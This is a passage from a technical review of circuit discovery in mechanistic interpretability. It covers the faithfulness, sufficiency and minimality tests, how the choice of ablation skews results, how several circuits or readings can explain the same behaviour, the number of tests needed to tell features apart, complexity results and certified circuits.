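The search reports only the sum of the contributions. A score of −2 could come from −2 for the name and 0 for the position, from 0 and −2, or from −1 and −1. Contributions of +2 and −2 would cancel, and the search would discard a head that affects the answer in two ways. Real patching has the same ambiguity because it also replaces the whole activation and records one number. A more accurate estimate or a more faithful circuit doesn't remove it. Conmy and colleagues therefore leave it to the researcher to form and test hypotheses about each component's function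 after the search.

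## What tests of a whole circuit establish

Once a search has produced a circuit, researchers test it as a whole. They commonly use five criteria, though authors differ on the names and exact formulas.

### Five criteria

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. The benchmark formula given earlier compares average logit differences, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the model's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 5 on one and 1 on the other, both average 3 and the circuit gets a perfect score. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use a measure that doesn't allow this:

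F(C) = average over prompts x of KL( p(· | x) ‖ p_C(· | x, x̃) ).

Here p is the full model's distribution over next tokens, and p_C is the circuit's distribution when all edges outside C carry activations from the corrupted prompt x̃. A lower F means a closer match, and F is zero only if the two distributions match on every prompt.

| Criterion | Test | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Keep only the circuit and compare its output with the model's | The circuit lacks something that shapes the output |
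| Sufficiency | Keep only the circuit and measure its accuracy | The right answer depends on edges outside the circuit |
| Necessity | Remove the circuit and keep everything else | The other edges can do the task without it |
| Completeness | Remove the same parts from the circuit and from the model, and compare the effects | The circuit omits parts that take over when others fail |
| Minimality | Remove parts of the circuit | The circuit contains parts it could do without |

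The criteria can conflict. Suppose either of two heads, A and B, can supply the answer alone. A circuit with only A is sufficient and minimal but fails the necessity test, because B still supplies the answer after A is removed. A circuit with both heads passes the necessity test but isn't minimal. The Backup Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit raise this problem, since they matter mainly after the main Name Movers stop working. All five criteria also concern a single task, so none measures how removing the circuit affects other tasks.

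### The choice of ablation

Every one of these tests depends on how researchers remove an edge. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, listed six choices that define an ablation:

- the size of the units
- whether to replace nodes or edges
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to corrupt a normal run or repair a corrupted one
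- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

In a comparison of earlier studies, each differed from all the others in at least one methodological choice. Faithfulness scores proved highly sensitive to such choices, so a score partly reflects the researcher's method.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six known circuits. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model outscore each other about equally often. The independence test checks whether the model's score on an example is unrelated to its score with the circuit removed. The minimality test adds a random path to the circuit and checks whether removing an edge of the original circuit does more damage than removing an edge of that path.

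Two of the circuits came from transformers that other researchers had compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit was known. Both passed all three tests. Two more circuits came from toy models. The one for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. Both circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

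On IOI and Greater-Than, replacing the circuit's activations with those from corrupted prompts unexpectedly did more damage than replacing the entire model's activations. This did not happen when the replacement activations were zeros. This is probably because replacing everything is the same as running the model on the corrupted prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts, a combination that would never normally occur. A large drop in performance after removing a circuit may therefore come partly from this mixing.

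The replacement value also changes which circuit a search finds. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC on IOI several times with one threshold, varying only the order in which it visited the heads in each layer. The circuits averaged 353 edges when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts and 2,195 when they were zeros.

### Why minimality is hard to check

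Proving that no smaller part of a circuit would suffice requires testing every subset of its edges. A circuit with k edges has 2ᵏ subsets, so 13 edges give 8,192 subsets, and the count for 400 edges has 121 digits. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, notes that searching for a minimal circuit is intractable, so practical methods only approximate it.

Removing edges one at a time is a poor substitute for testing the whole circuit. Chen and colleagues found a circuit of only three edges that gave the right answer on 86.7% of IOI prompts when they set everything else to zero. When they removed any one of these edges from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher, so judging by single removals, all three would have seemed unnecessary. When they removed any two, accuracy fell to about 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

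*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) made exhaustive checks possible by changing the model. The method adds an adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Each round removes up to 30% of the remaining edges, starting with those that EAP-IG scores lowest, and trains the adapter so the reduced circuit reproduces the original model's outputs. If task accuracy or general language modelling worsens too much, the method undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

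Across four tasks and eight models, the condensed circuits were smaller than EAP-IG's in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without the adapter found larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, so most of the reduction came from training.

For each of the 19 circuits with 13 edges or fewer, Senthil Kumar tested every subset of the edges. Eleven circuits had no smaller faithful subset. Seven had one to three more edges than they needed, and in the remaining circuit the method had kept 12 edges when 3 were enough.

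Senthil Kumar also measured what share of edges matter individually, counting an edge if removing it lowered accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. In condensed circuits with eight edges or fewer, the median share was 100%. Over circuits of all sizes, the median was between 2.5% and 15%, depending on the task. In ordinary circuits of matching accuracy, it was 0%. So most edges in a typical circuit have no large effect on their own, and researchers can't work out what they do by removing them one at a time. Removing edges in pairs showed that they also depend on each other. In all 48 runs tested this way, there was at least one pair for which removing both edges had a different effect from the sum of removing each alone.

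These results apply to the adapted models, which may work more neatly than the originals. The condensed models chose the same answer as the originals on a median of 96.5% of test examples. On IOI, Senthil Kumar also swapped the information that the S-Inhibition Heads supposedly pass on. The answer changed as predicted in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, but only 64.5% in unmodified GPT-2 small. Training seems to have brought the model closer to the published explanation.

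### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a minimal circuit may not be the only one. Researchers listed every candidate explanation of some tiny networks and found that many passed all the tests, and studies of language models have now found similar results. Chen and colleagues searched for an IOI circuit in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, yet both were 100% accurate with everything else set to zero. Across twenty searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit with the penalty, and only 20 did without it.

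Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that many subgraphs can produce the answer in isolation. They draw a stronger conclusion, that the model contains several mechanisms, all active in normal operation, that can each do the task. Their own figures give some reason to doubt this. Accuracy was 46% after they removed the first circuit, although this removed only 96 of the second circuit's edges. If the second circuit were doing the task independently in the intact model, it should have continued to do so after the removal, unless those 96 edges are crucial.

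The search objective also affects how much the circuits overlap. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning repeatedly on IOI and scored only the correct answer, the two least similar circuits had an overlap of 0.06 (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit). When they required the circuit to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap was 0.34, which suggests that a stricter target leaves fewer solutions.

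### Different edges, same computation

Makou and colleagues investigated whether differences between circuits reflect differences in what the model computes. They used a copying task in which each prompt has five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model must produce the target. They drew all the words in a prompt from one of four bands, based on how often the words occur in the models' training data. They matched the bands for word length and added a control condition with words from all four. The task is the same in every band, so any difference between the circuits comes from the words or from the method used to find the circuits.

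Three runs of ACDC per condition, each with new prompts, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters produced 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Across all five models, removing any one of the circuits left accuracy at or close to zero.

The evidence that the circuits were specialised by word frequency was weak. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words had more edges, and in all five models, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. But the difference in overlap was only 0.013 to 0.032, and repeated searches within one band found substantially different edges. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three of its circuits.

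Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences had a function by starting with the edges common to all five conditions and adding the edges that ACDC had found for only one band. If those edges did something particular to that band, they should have raised accuracy on it much more than on the others. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, a ratio of 97%. The ratio was at least 81% in every model. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that was missing with only the edges common to all five.

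In a second experiment, which did not use the circuits, the researchers copied the residual stream at the final position of a prompt from one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and whether the bands matched made almost no difference.

Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In the largest model, circuits for the two bands of rarer words were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits for the more common bands were 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, edges specific to one band again helped on the other bands almost as much as on their own, but neither the size difference nor the uneven transfer reappeared consistently.

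These methods might have been unable to detect a difference. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue required the model to copy from the prompt, and another required it to recall a memorised pairing. They confirmed with separate ablations that six of the models used attention heads for copying and MLPs for recall. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The methods can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct.

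Makou and colleagues also showed that source-level evaluation, a common way of testing circuits, overstates their accuracy. It keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If a search selects one of a head's 50 outgoing edges, source-level evaluation also keeps the other 49, while edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected one. For the core common to all five conditions, source-level accuracy was 22 percentage points higher than edge-level accuracy in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest. Complete circuits in the largest model were already about 88% accurate at edge level, which leaves less room for source-level evaluation to inflate their accuracy.

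### A conflicting result

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) disputes the idea that different circuits are interchangeable. Mahale studied whether two competent analysts would report the same explanation of a model, in the context of audits under the EU's AI Act. He searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small while varying the search objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt wording and sample of prompts. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit.

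The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. Pairs agreed on 60% of examples, meaning both circuits were right or both were wrong. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable. The most common description of a circuit, from 41% of combinations, placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, while the next most common, from 28%, placed it in late layers.

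Differences in experimental design explain much of this disagreement. Makou and colleagues varied only the wording of the prompts, while Mahale also varied the objective of the search. Changing the prompt wording or the sample of prompts, the two choices closest to Makou and colleagues' experiment, had almost no effect on how often Mahale's descriptions conflicted.

Many of Mahale's circuits also barely worked. A third of them had only ten edges, and circuits of the least accurate size were right 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. Two circuits performing at chance will agree about half the time and have a kappa near zero, whatever components they contain. But this can't be the whole explanation, because kappa was still below 0.05 at sizes where circuits were up to 95% accurate.

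The two studies also mean different things by "interchangeable". In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples, which is well above 60% but close to what their accuracy alone would produce. The circuits averaged 88–96% accuracy on their own bands, and two circuits that accurate would agree on about 79–92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. Agreement therefore gives Makou and colleagues little more evidence of shared function than it gives Mahale. Their main evidence is the added edges and the copied activations, which show that the bands use the same computation, but not that every circuit makes the same mistakes. Both findings can be true. A direct test would apply Makou and colleagues' transfer experiments to the most accurate of Mahale's circuits, preferably in more than one model.

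### One circuit, several mechanisms

Conversely, a single circuit can combine several mechanisms. Most search methods score each edge on every example and average the scores over the dataset. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) object in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that this assumes the model handles all the examples the same way. The search returns one circuit whether or not that assumption holds.

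They demonstrated the problem with an equal mix of addition and entity binding, a task in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in a given box. In Llama-3.1, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored only 0.12 on addition, so the tasks seem to rely on different mechanisms. Yet the circuit from the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, better than the 0.60 of the dedicated circuit. These scores gave no sign that it combined two mechanisms, although 28% of its edges appeared in both dedicated circuits, 15% only in the one for addition and 55% only in the one for entity binding.

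The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that changed the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit for one variant worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. One-way transfer is ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. The seven pairs with no transfer are better evidence of separate mechanisms, and they all involved IOI or entity binding.

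Sun found comparable variation in addition. In Gemma-2-2B, the ranking of edges by importance changed with the number of digits in each operand. The 64 combinations of operand lengths fell into about five families with similar rankings, but a looser cut-off for similarity put them all in one family. The model's accuracy also changed depending on whether the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

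As a remedy, Rai and colleagues scored every edge on each example separately, clustered examples with similar scores, and then found a circuit for each cluster. When the data mixed different tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task. In the seven pairs that had failed to transfer either way, the method mostly put the two variants in different clusters. The resulting circuits showed a clear division of labour in four of the seven pairs and a weaker one in a fifth, compared with two of seven for random groups. For the remaining pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Clustering can therefore suggest where mechanisms differ, but so far it works best where the difference is large.

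### What a perfect score leaves open

The tests above also keep or replace each component's whole activation, so they leave the ambiguity of patching scores unresolved, even for a circuit that passes them all with one mechanism, no spare edges and outputs identical to the model's. In the IOI circuit, for example, they would treat the name and position information from the S-Inhibition Heads as one piece. Makou and colleagues therefore say that their results don't cover specialisation among the features inside a component.

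Knowing a component's role in other settings doesn't establish which feature it acts on either. Makou and colleagues cite work in which a name-moving head kept the same general role across IOI templates, but the internal signals it carried differed between templates.

The three-edge circuit that Chen and colleagues found may be a more extreme case. Its only attention head is 10.7, which Wang and colleagues had classed as a Negative Name Mover because it lowers the logits of the names it attends to. The three edges supply what the head copies but not the inputs that determine where it attends, so it probably spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. Since "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, the head would lower the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary", the correct answer. If this is right, the circuit's answer depends on how often each name occurs, whereas in the intact model the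 same head attends to particular names and lowers the logit of the correct one.

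## Why one circuit allows several readings, and how the tests add up

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests. The term comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't identify either number, however often they check the sum.

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They trained small networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, so they could list and test every candidate explanation, and many passed. According to Makou and colleagues' summary, several circuits made no errors, a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network. An algorithm matches if each of its variables corresponds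 to some part of the network, and swapping that part's activation between inputs always changes the output as the algorithm predicts. The number of valid explanations rose steeply with network size.

### How several explanations can be right

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to show how several circuits can be perfect at once. The network has six components and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It combines the components' outputs with exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

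| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| A | x₂ |
| B₁ and B₂ | x₁ |
| C₁ and C₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| D | always 0 |

The two Bs cancel, as do the two Cs, so the network outputs x₂. The six components have 64 subsets, and 16 of these output x₂ for every input. Five of the 16 contain no smaller subset that works: A alone, and the four pairs that combine one B with one C. A copies x₂, while a pair recovers it by cancelling x₁ from a mixture. Both accounts fit the network's behaviour perfectly. Single ablations can't distinguish them, because removing any component except D makes the full network wrong.

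One circuit can also have several readings. Suppose two neurons, P and Q, compute the XOR of x₁ and x₂. P outputs x₁ + x₂, Q outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the network answers 1 if P − 2Q is above ½. In one reading, P detects whether at least one input is on, and Q cancels the answer when both are. In another, P counts the inputs that are on, and Q corrects the count when it reaches 2. Now take a run where P is 1 and Q is 0, and replace P's value with 2, its value when both inputs are on. The first reading predicts no change, since at least one input is on either way. The second predicts that P − 2Q rises from 1 to 2. The network answers 1 in both cases, so we can tell the readings apart only by looking at P − 2Q before the threshold.

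*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that interpretations depend on the level of abstraction. It defines an interpretation as a causal model whose outputs match the circuit's to within a chosen error. Under this definition, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though a useless one, and choosing different variables gives different interpretations. A circuit therefore can't have a unique interpretation unless researchers first fix the kind of variable they want.

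### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation need only let people predict and control the model. By that standard, the two readings of P are equally good for anyone who cares only about the final answer. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, or several complementary ones, for people who want a unique explanation, perhaps because they think understanding requires one.

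The pragmatic reply works only when the readings predict the same results for every input and intervention that matters, not just for those tested so far. For example, the name and position accounts of the S-Inhibition Heads predicted the same result for ablation but different results for swapping the first two names. Someone who wanted to control the model would need to know which account was right.

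It is harder to say how far the results from tiny networks carry over to language models. Makou and colleagues think their findings in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters suggest that the problem persists, but they leave open whether it also affects circuits built from learned features. Nobody can repeat the full enumeration at that scale, because even GPT-2 small, with 32,491 edges, has 2 to the power of 32,491 possible subgraphs.

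Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did a partial enumeration in real language models, selecting 12 MLP neurons at a time and testing all 4,096 subsets. The questions had two steps. One, for example, goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. Yavuz patched the neurons' activations from the first-step question, whose answer is "Simba", into the full question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

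The full group was rarely necessary. In the 28 cases, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for this comparison after seeing some of the results.

The study shows that different sets of neurons can have the same effect in real language models, even among 12 preselected candidates. It doesn't show that these sets all carry the same information. Patching them with activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect comes from disrupting that answer rather than supplying "Simba".

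### Two features in one component

As the formula for attribution patching showed, one score can also combine the effects of several features in a single component. A little more algebra shows what it takes to separate them. Suppose a component's output is a·u + b·v. Here u and v are the directions of two features, and a and b are the amounts of each feature present. A later part of the model reads the output along a direction w, so it receives

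w · (a·u + b·v) = a(w · u) + b(w · v).

The number w · u measures how much the later part uses the first feature, and w · v how much it uses the second. If w · v is zero, the component carries the second feature but the later part does not use it. A probing classifier could still find that feature in the component's output.

Replacing the component's output with zero removes a(w · u) + b(w · v), which gives one measurement with two unknowns, w · u and w · v. More prompts help only if they change the ratio of a to b. If the two features always occur in equal amounts on the task, then b = a and the effect is a(w · u + w · v). A thousand such prompts would give a very accurate estimate of the sum w · u + w · v but would not determine either term.

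For example, suppose a and b are both 1 on every task prompt and ablation always removes 3 units. All three accounts below fit these results, but a prompt that contains only the first feature distinguishes them.

| Account | w · u | w · v | Ablation effect, both features present | Ablation effect, first feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first feature matters | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second matters | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
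| They work against each other | 5 | −2 | 3 | 5 |

The new prompt has to differ substantially from the old ones. If it lowered b only from 1 to 0.9, the experimenter would divide the change in the effect by 0.1 to get w · v. An error of 0.1 in the measured change would then become an error of 1 in the answer.

With k candidate features, there are k unknowns, so the experimenter needs k inputs whose feature mixtures are independent, meaning that no mixture is a weighted sum of the others. The original task supplies one of these inputs, so the experimenter needs k − 1 new ones.

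The derivation rests on three assumptions. The first is that the later part responds linearly, which is at best an approximation when the output passes through an MLP or changes where a head attends. The second is that the experimenter can vary or measure a and b separately, which is harder when u and v overlap, because each measurement then picks up some of the other feature. The third is that the list of candidate features is complete. If an unlisted feature always accompanies the first feature, even in the new prompts, the experimenter will credit the unlisted feature's effect to the first.

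*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves a related result about which inputs a system needs to make its decisions. If every combination of input values can occur, exactly one smallest set of inputs determines the decisions. If some combinations never occur, there can be several such sets. For example, suppose two inputs are always both 0 or both 1, and the two cases call for different decisions. Either input alone is then enough. If mixed cases can also occur, the first input may still be enough while the second is not.

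Simas also gives an example of a trained classifier that reads 16 blocks of an image of a handwritten digit. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to determine every prediction, but 15 were necessary over all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) combinations of block values. The theorem concerns the inputs to a fixed decision rule, not directions inside a transformer, but the remedy in both cases is to include examples in which the candidate features don't occur together. For some features, ordinary text can't supply all such examples. Every politician is a person, so no accurate text contains the politician feature without the person feature. The experimenter can only use text about people who aren't politicians or intervene on the activations directly.

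### What the replacement value measures

If the replacement contains the two features in amounts a′ and b′ instead of zero, a and b in the formula become a − a′ and b − b′, so a feature that is equally strong in both activations contributes nothing. Yavuz found a clear example in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin of the right answer over the wrong one by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect.

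The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average on other questions by only 0.12. Setting them to zero therefore removed a large, almost constant signal, while swapping in values from another question changed very little. The model depends on this signal, but there is no evidence that it relates to Paris or any other particular city.

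None of the usual checks on this group of neurons varied the feature in question, so they couldn't show whether the neurons carried it, even though the results looked excellent. Removing random neurons had no effect, the neurons' effects added up almost perfectly, and the same group mattered for reworded and entirely new questions.

### Counting the tests

Suppose a circuit contains m polysemantic components, each with k candidate features. A contrast compares two inputs that differ in one candidate feature by patching a component's activation from one input into a run on the other. If the components' effects add, the experimenter can study each component separately. Each component then needs k − 1 contrasts beyond the original task, for a total of m(k − 1). Ten components with three candidates each need 10 × 2 = 20 contrasts.

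If the effects don't add, the effect of one component's feature may depend on which features the other components act on. If each component acts on exactly one of its candidates, the circuit has kᵐ joint readings, or 3¹⁰ = 59,049 in the example. If each component can act on one or more of its three candidates, it has seven possibilities, and the circuit has 7¹⁰ joint readings, or about 282 million.

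One experiment can rule out many joint readings, so there may be no need to run as many experiments as there are readings. If every test could eliminate half of the remaining readings, 16 tests would be enough to narrow 59,049 readings down to one. But that requires knowing what each reading predicts. In the worst case, the effect of each combination is unrelated to the effects of the others, so the experimenter has to test every combination.

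A compromise is to assume that components interact only in pairs. Ten components form 45 pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of features, which makes 405 tests. The table gives the same counts for larger circuits, including one with 26 components, the number of heads in the IOI circuit.

| Components (three candidates each) | Effects add | Every pair, every combination | Joint readings |
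|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 405 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,710 | 3.5 billion |
| 26 | 52 | 2,925 | 2.5 trillion |
| 50 | 100 | 11,025 | about 7 × 10²³ |

This accounting assumes that the list of candidates is complete, that every contrast changes only the feature it is meant to change, and that each test has a clear result. In practice, one test usually means averaging over many prompts.

Which column applies depends on how strongly components interact, and the evidence on this is mixed. In Yavuz's two-step questions, adding up the effects of single neurons explained 84–90% of the variation in the effects of subsets. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had a combined effect that clearly differed from the sum of their separate effects. But subsets had on average only about 80% of the predicted effect, so the test for pairs may have missed many small interactions. Other units can interact more,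 as the backup heads in the IOI circuit and the edges in Senthil Kumar's condensed circuits do.

An experimenter can first use ablations to find which pairs of components interact, then test combinations only for those pairs. For 10 components, the first step takes 10 single ablations and 45 joint ones. If one pair interacts, which is about what Yavuz's rates would suggest, that pair needs nine combinations. With the 20 ordinary contrasts, the total is 84 tests instead of 405. This method can miss an interaction because ablation replaces all of a component's features at once, so two interactions of opposite sign could cancel.

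### Work that components can share

One set of prompts can be used to test every component, because each run of the model produces all of their activations. If the 10 components share the same three candidate features, the whole circuit needs only two contrasts, which require three versions of each prompt. The circuit may need up to 20 different contrasts if every component has its own candidates.

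Gradient approximations save computation in a similar way. With two contrasts, attribution patching takes the same few passes whether it scores 10 components or 10,000. Its estimates can miss important components, so they are better for choosing what to test than for drawing final conclusions.

The number of exact interventions still grows with m, the number of components. Patching 10 components separately on two contrasts takes 20 patched runs for each prompt, and 100 components take 200. Patching several components together can save runs when most of them have no effect, but a group with no overall effect may contain two components whose effects cancel. Besides the computing time, a person or an AI agent has to devise the contrasts and interpret the results.

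### Which searches are hard

The counts above assume the circuit is already known. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard many versions of the problem of finding a circuit are. They treated a circuit as a set of neurons in a multi-layer perceptron and distinguished circuits that need to work on particular inputs from those that need to work on every possible input.

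A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. coNP problems are their counterparts, in which a counterexample is quick to check. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that researchers believe are even harder.

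| Task | For particular inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit within a size limit that reproduces the output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find one that also contains no smaller working circuit | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set that changes the output when fixed at a chosen value | NP-complete | NP-hard |
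| Find a small set that produces a target output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set that overlaps with every working circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Confirm that no small ablation within a chosen set changes the output | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a working circuit and one neuron it cannot lose | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find a patched set and one neuron it cannot lose | Polynomial time | Open |
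| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Open |

The hard search problems remain hard even when the network is shallow. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that, for most of them, no efficient algorithm finds good approximate solutions under five standard definitions of approximation. Counting the circuits that work on a given input is hard too, so there is no efficient general way to tell how many alternatives a published circuit has.

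Given these results, ACDC is unlikely to solve the general problem of finding minimal circuits, because it runs in polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues point out that it is well suited to the easier goal of finding a working circuit with at least one indispensable part. Such a circuit may also contain any number of unnecessary parts.

The proofs concern the worst case, and the structure of some trained networks could make the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. Transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons, so the results are relevant to searches for circuits of neurons inside them. The results do not show that working out which feature a known component acts on is hard. The closest task in the table is the last one, which is easy because it only requires running the inputs and checking whether each neuron's activation crosses a threshold.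 The theorem takes as given two sets of inputs that differ only in the intended feature, and supplying those sets is the difficult part.

### What researchers have proved about particular circuits

Several groups published provable guarantees for circuits in 2026. Hadad and colleagues adapted software that verifies neural networks. They joined a network to a copy containing only the circuit and used the software to prove that the two outputs stayed within a set distance for every input in a continuous region around some examples. A second guarantee is that the circuit stays close to the model when the remaining components are replaced with any values they could take over a continuous range of inputs.

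The researchers certified four small networks that process images, which they divided into 8, 31, 48 and 72 components. These were neurons in one network and convolutional filters (units that each detect a pattern across an image) in the others. Finding a circuit with a guarantee for the input region took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, while a search that only checked sample inputs took less than a second. The faster search found circuits of similar size, but only 10–47% of them stayed faithful throughout the region.

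Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four degrees of minimality, which they illustrate with the XOR network.

| Kind of minimality | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable | A, B₁, B₂, C₁, C₂ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks the circuit | A, B₁, B₂ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | B₁, C₁ |
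| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | A |

In a network with 72 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about 7 faithfulness checks, and finding a locally minimal one takes up to 2,628. A single pass of 72 checks can produce a subset-minimal circuit, but only if adding components never makes a working circuit fail. The XOR network doesn't meet this condition, because A works alone but A and B₁ together do not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds under certain combinations of their two guarantees.

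In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a different guarantee, which scales to GPT-2 small. They repeatedly delete a random subset of the example prompts, run an existing search method on the rest, and keep only the edges that almost every run selects. They can then prove, with 99.9% confidence, that this procedure would still select each of these edges after a limited number of changes to the set of prompts. With 1,000 random subsets, it takes only about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search, because the runs share most of their computation.

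On IOI, the certified circuit needed 12.9% of the edges to reach 100% accuracy, compared with 30% for EAP-IG. The guarantee covers only whether the procedure includes an edge and doesn't establish what the edge does. If two features occur together in every prompt, they still do after prompts are deleted at random, so the circuit can be stable even when it is unclear which feature it acts on.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) comes closer to proving what a circuit computes. In a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, Somani verified circuits of three and six edges that choose the correct closing quotation mark or bracket. For each of 128 inputs, the proofs show that the circuit agrees with a short symbolic program and that its answer stays the same when the final activation changes slightly. They also show that every edge is necessary for at least one input.

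Somani then verified a three-edge circuit for quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2 small, on 1,280 fixed prompts. The model differed from an ordinary trained transformer because Somani had replaced its attention and activation functions, removed its normalisation steps, and substituted symbolic programs for the attention heads in the circuit. The circuit for brackets in a model of this size was exact only when it kept all 144 heads, even though the two tasks require nearly the same procedure.

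Agreement with a program doesn't prove that the model uses it. When Somani installed programs in the small transformer and retrained it in the ordinary way, the model recovered its performance by routing information around them. For the larger model, Somani froze all the other weights so that training could not create a new route.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that methods for proving or formally verifying properties of networks still work only on small models, and that they certify behaviour without establishing that a circuit is the only correct one. One of Somani's proofs does limit which features the circuit's choice can depend on. It shows that the circuit chooses the same quotation mark when specified irrelevant parts of the prompt change, which rules out any reading in which those parts affect the choice. But the proof covers only the circuit's final decision,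 so a component inside could still respond to an irrelevant feature if later components cancel its effect.

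## Ablation experiments across several tasks

Ablating a component on one task can show that the task depends on it, but not whether the component does something specific to that task or something that every task needs. Researchers repeat the ablation on other tasks to find out.

### The design

Suppose that removing a set of attention heads and MLP blocks lowers a model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 35%. Some of that 60-point drop may be general damage, since removing any large set of parts harms a model. To estimate how much, researchers also remove a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. If that lowers accuracy to 80%, about 15 of the 60 points could be general damage. Researchers also need to test the model on unrelated tasks, because if removing the original set harms those just as much, the set isn't specific to addition.

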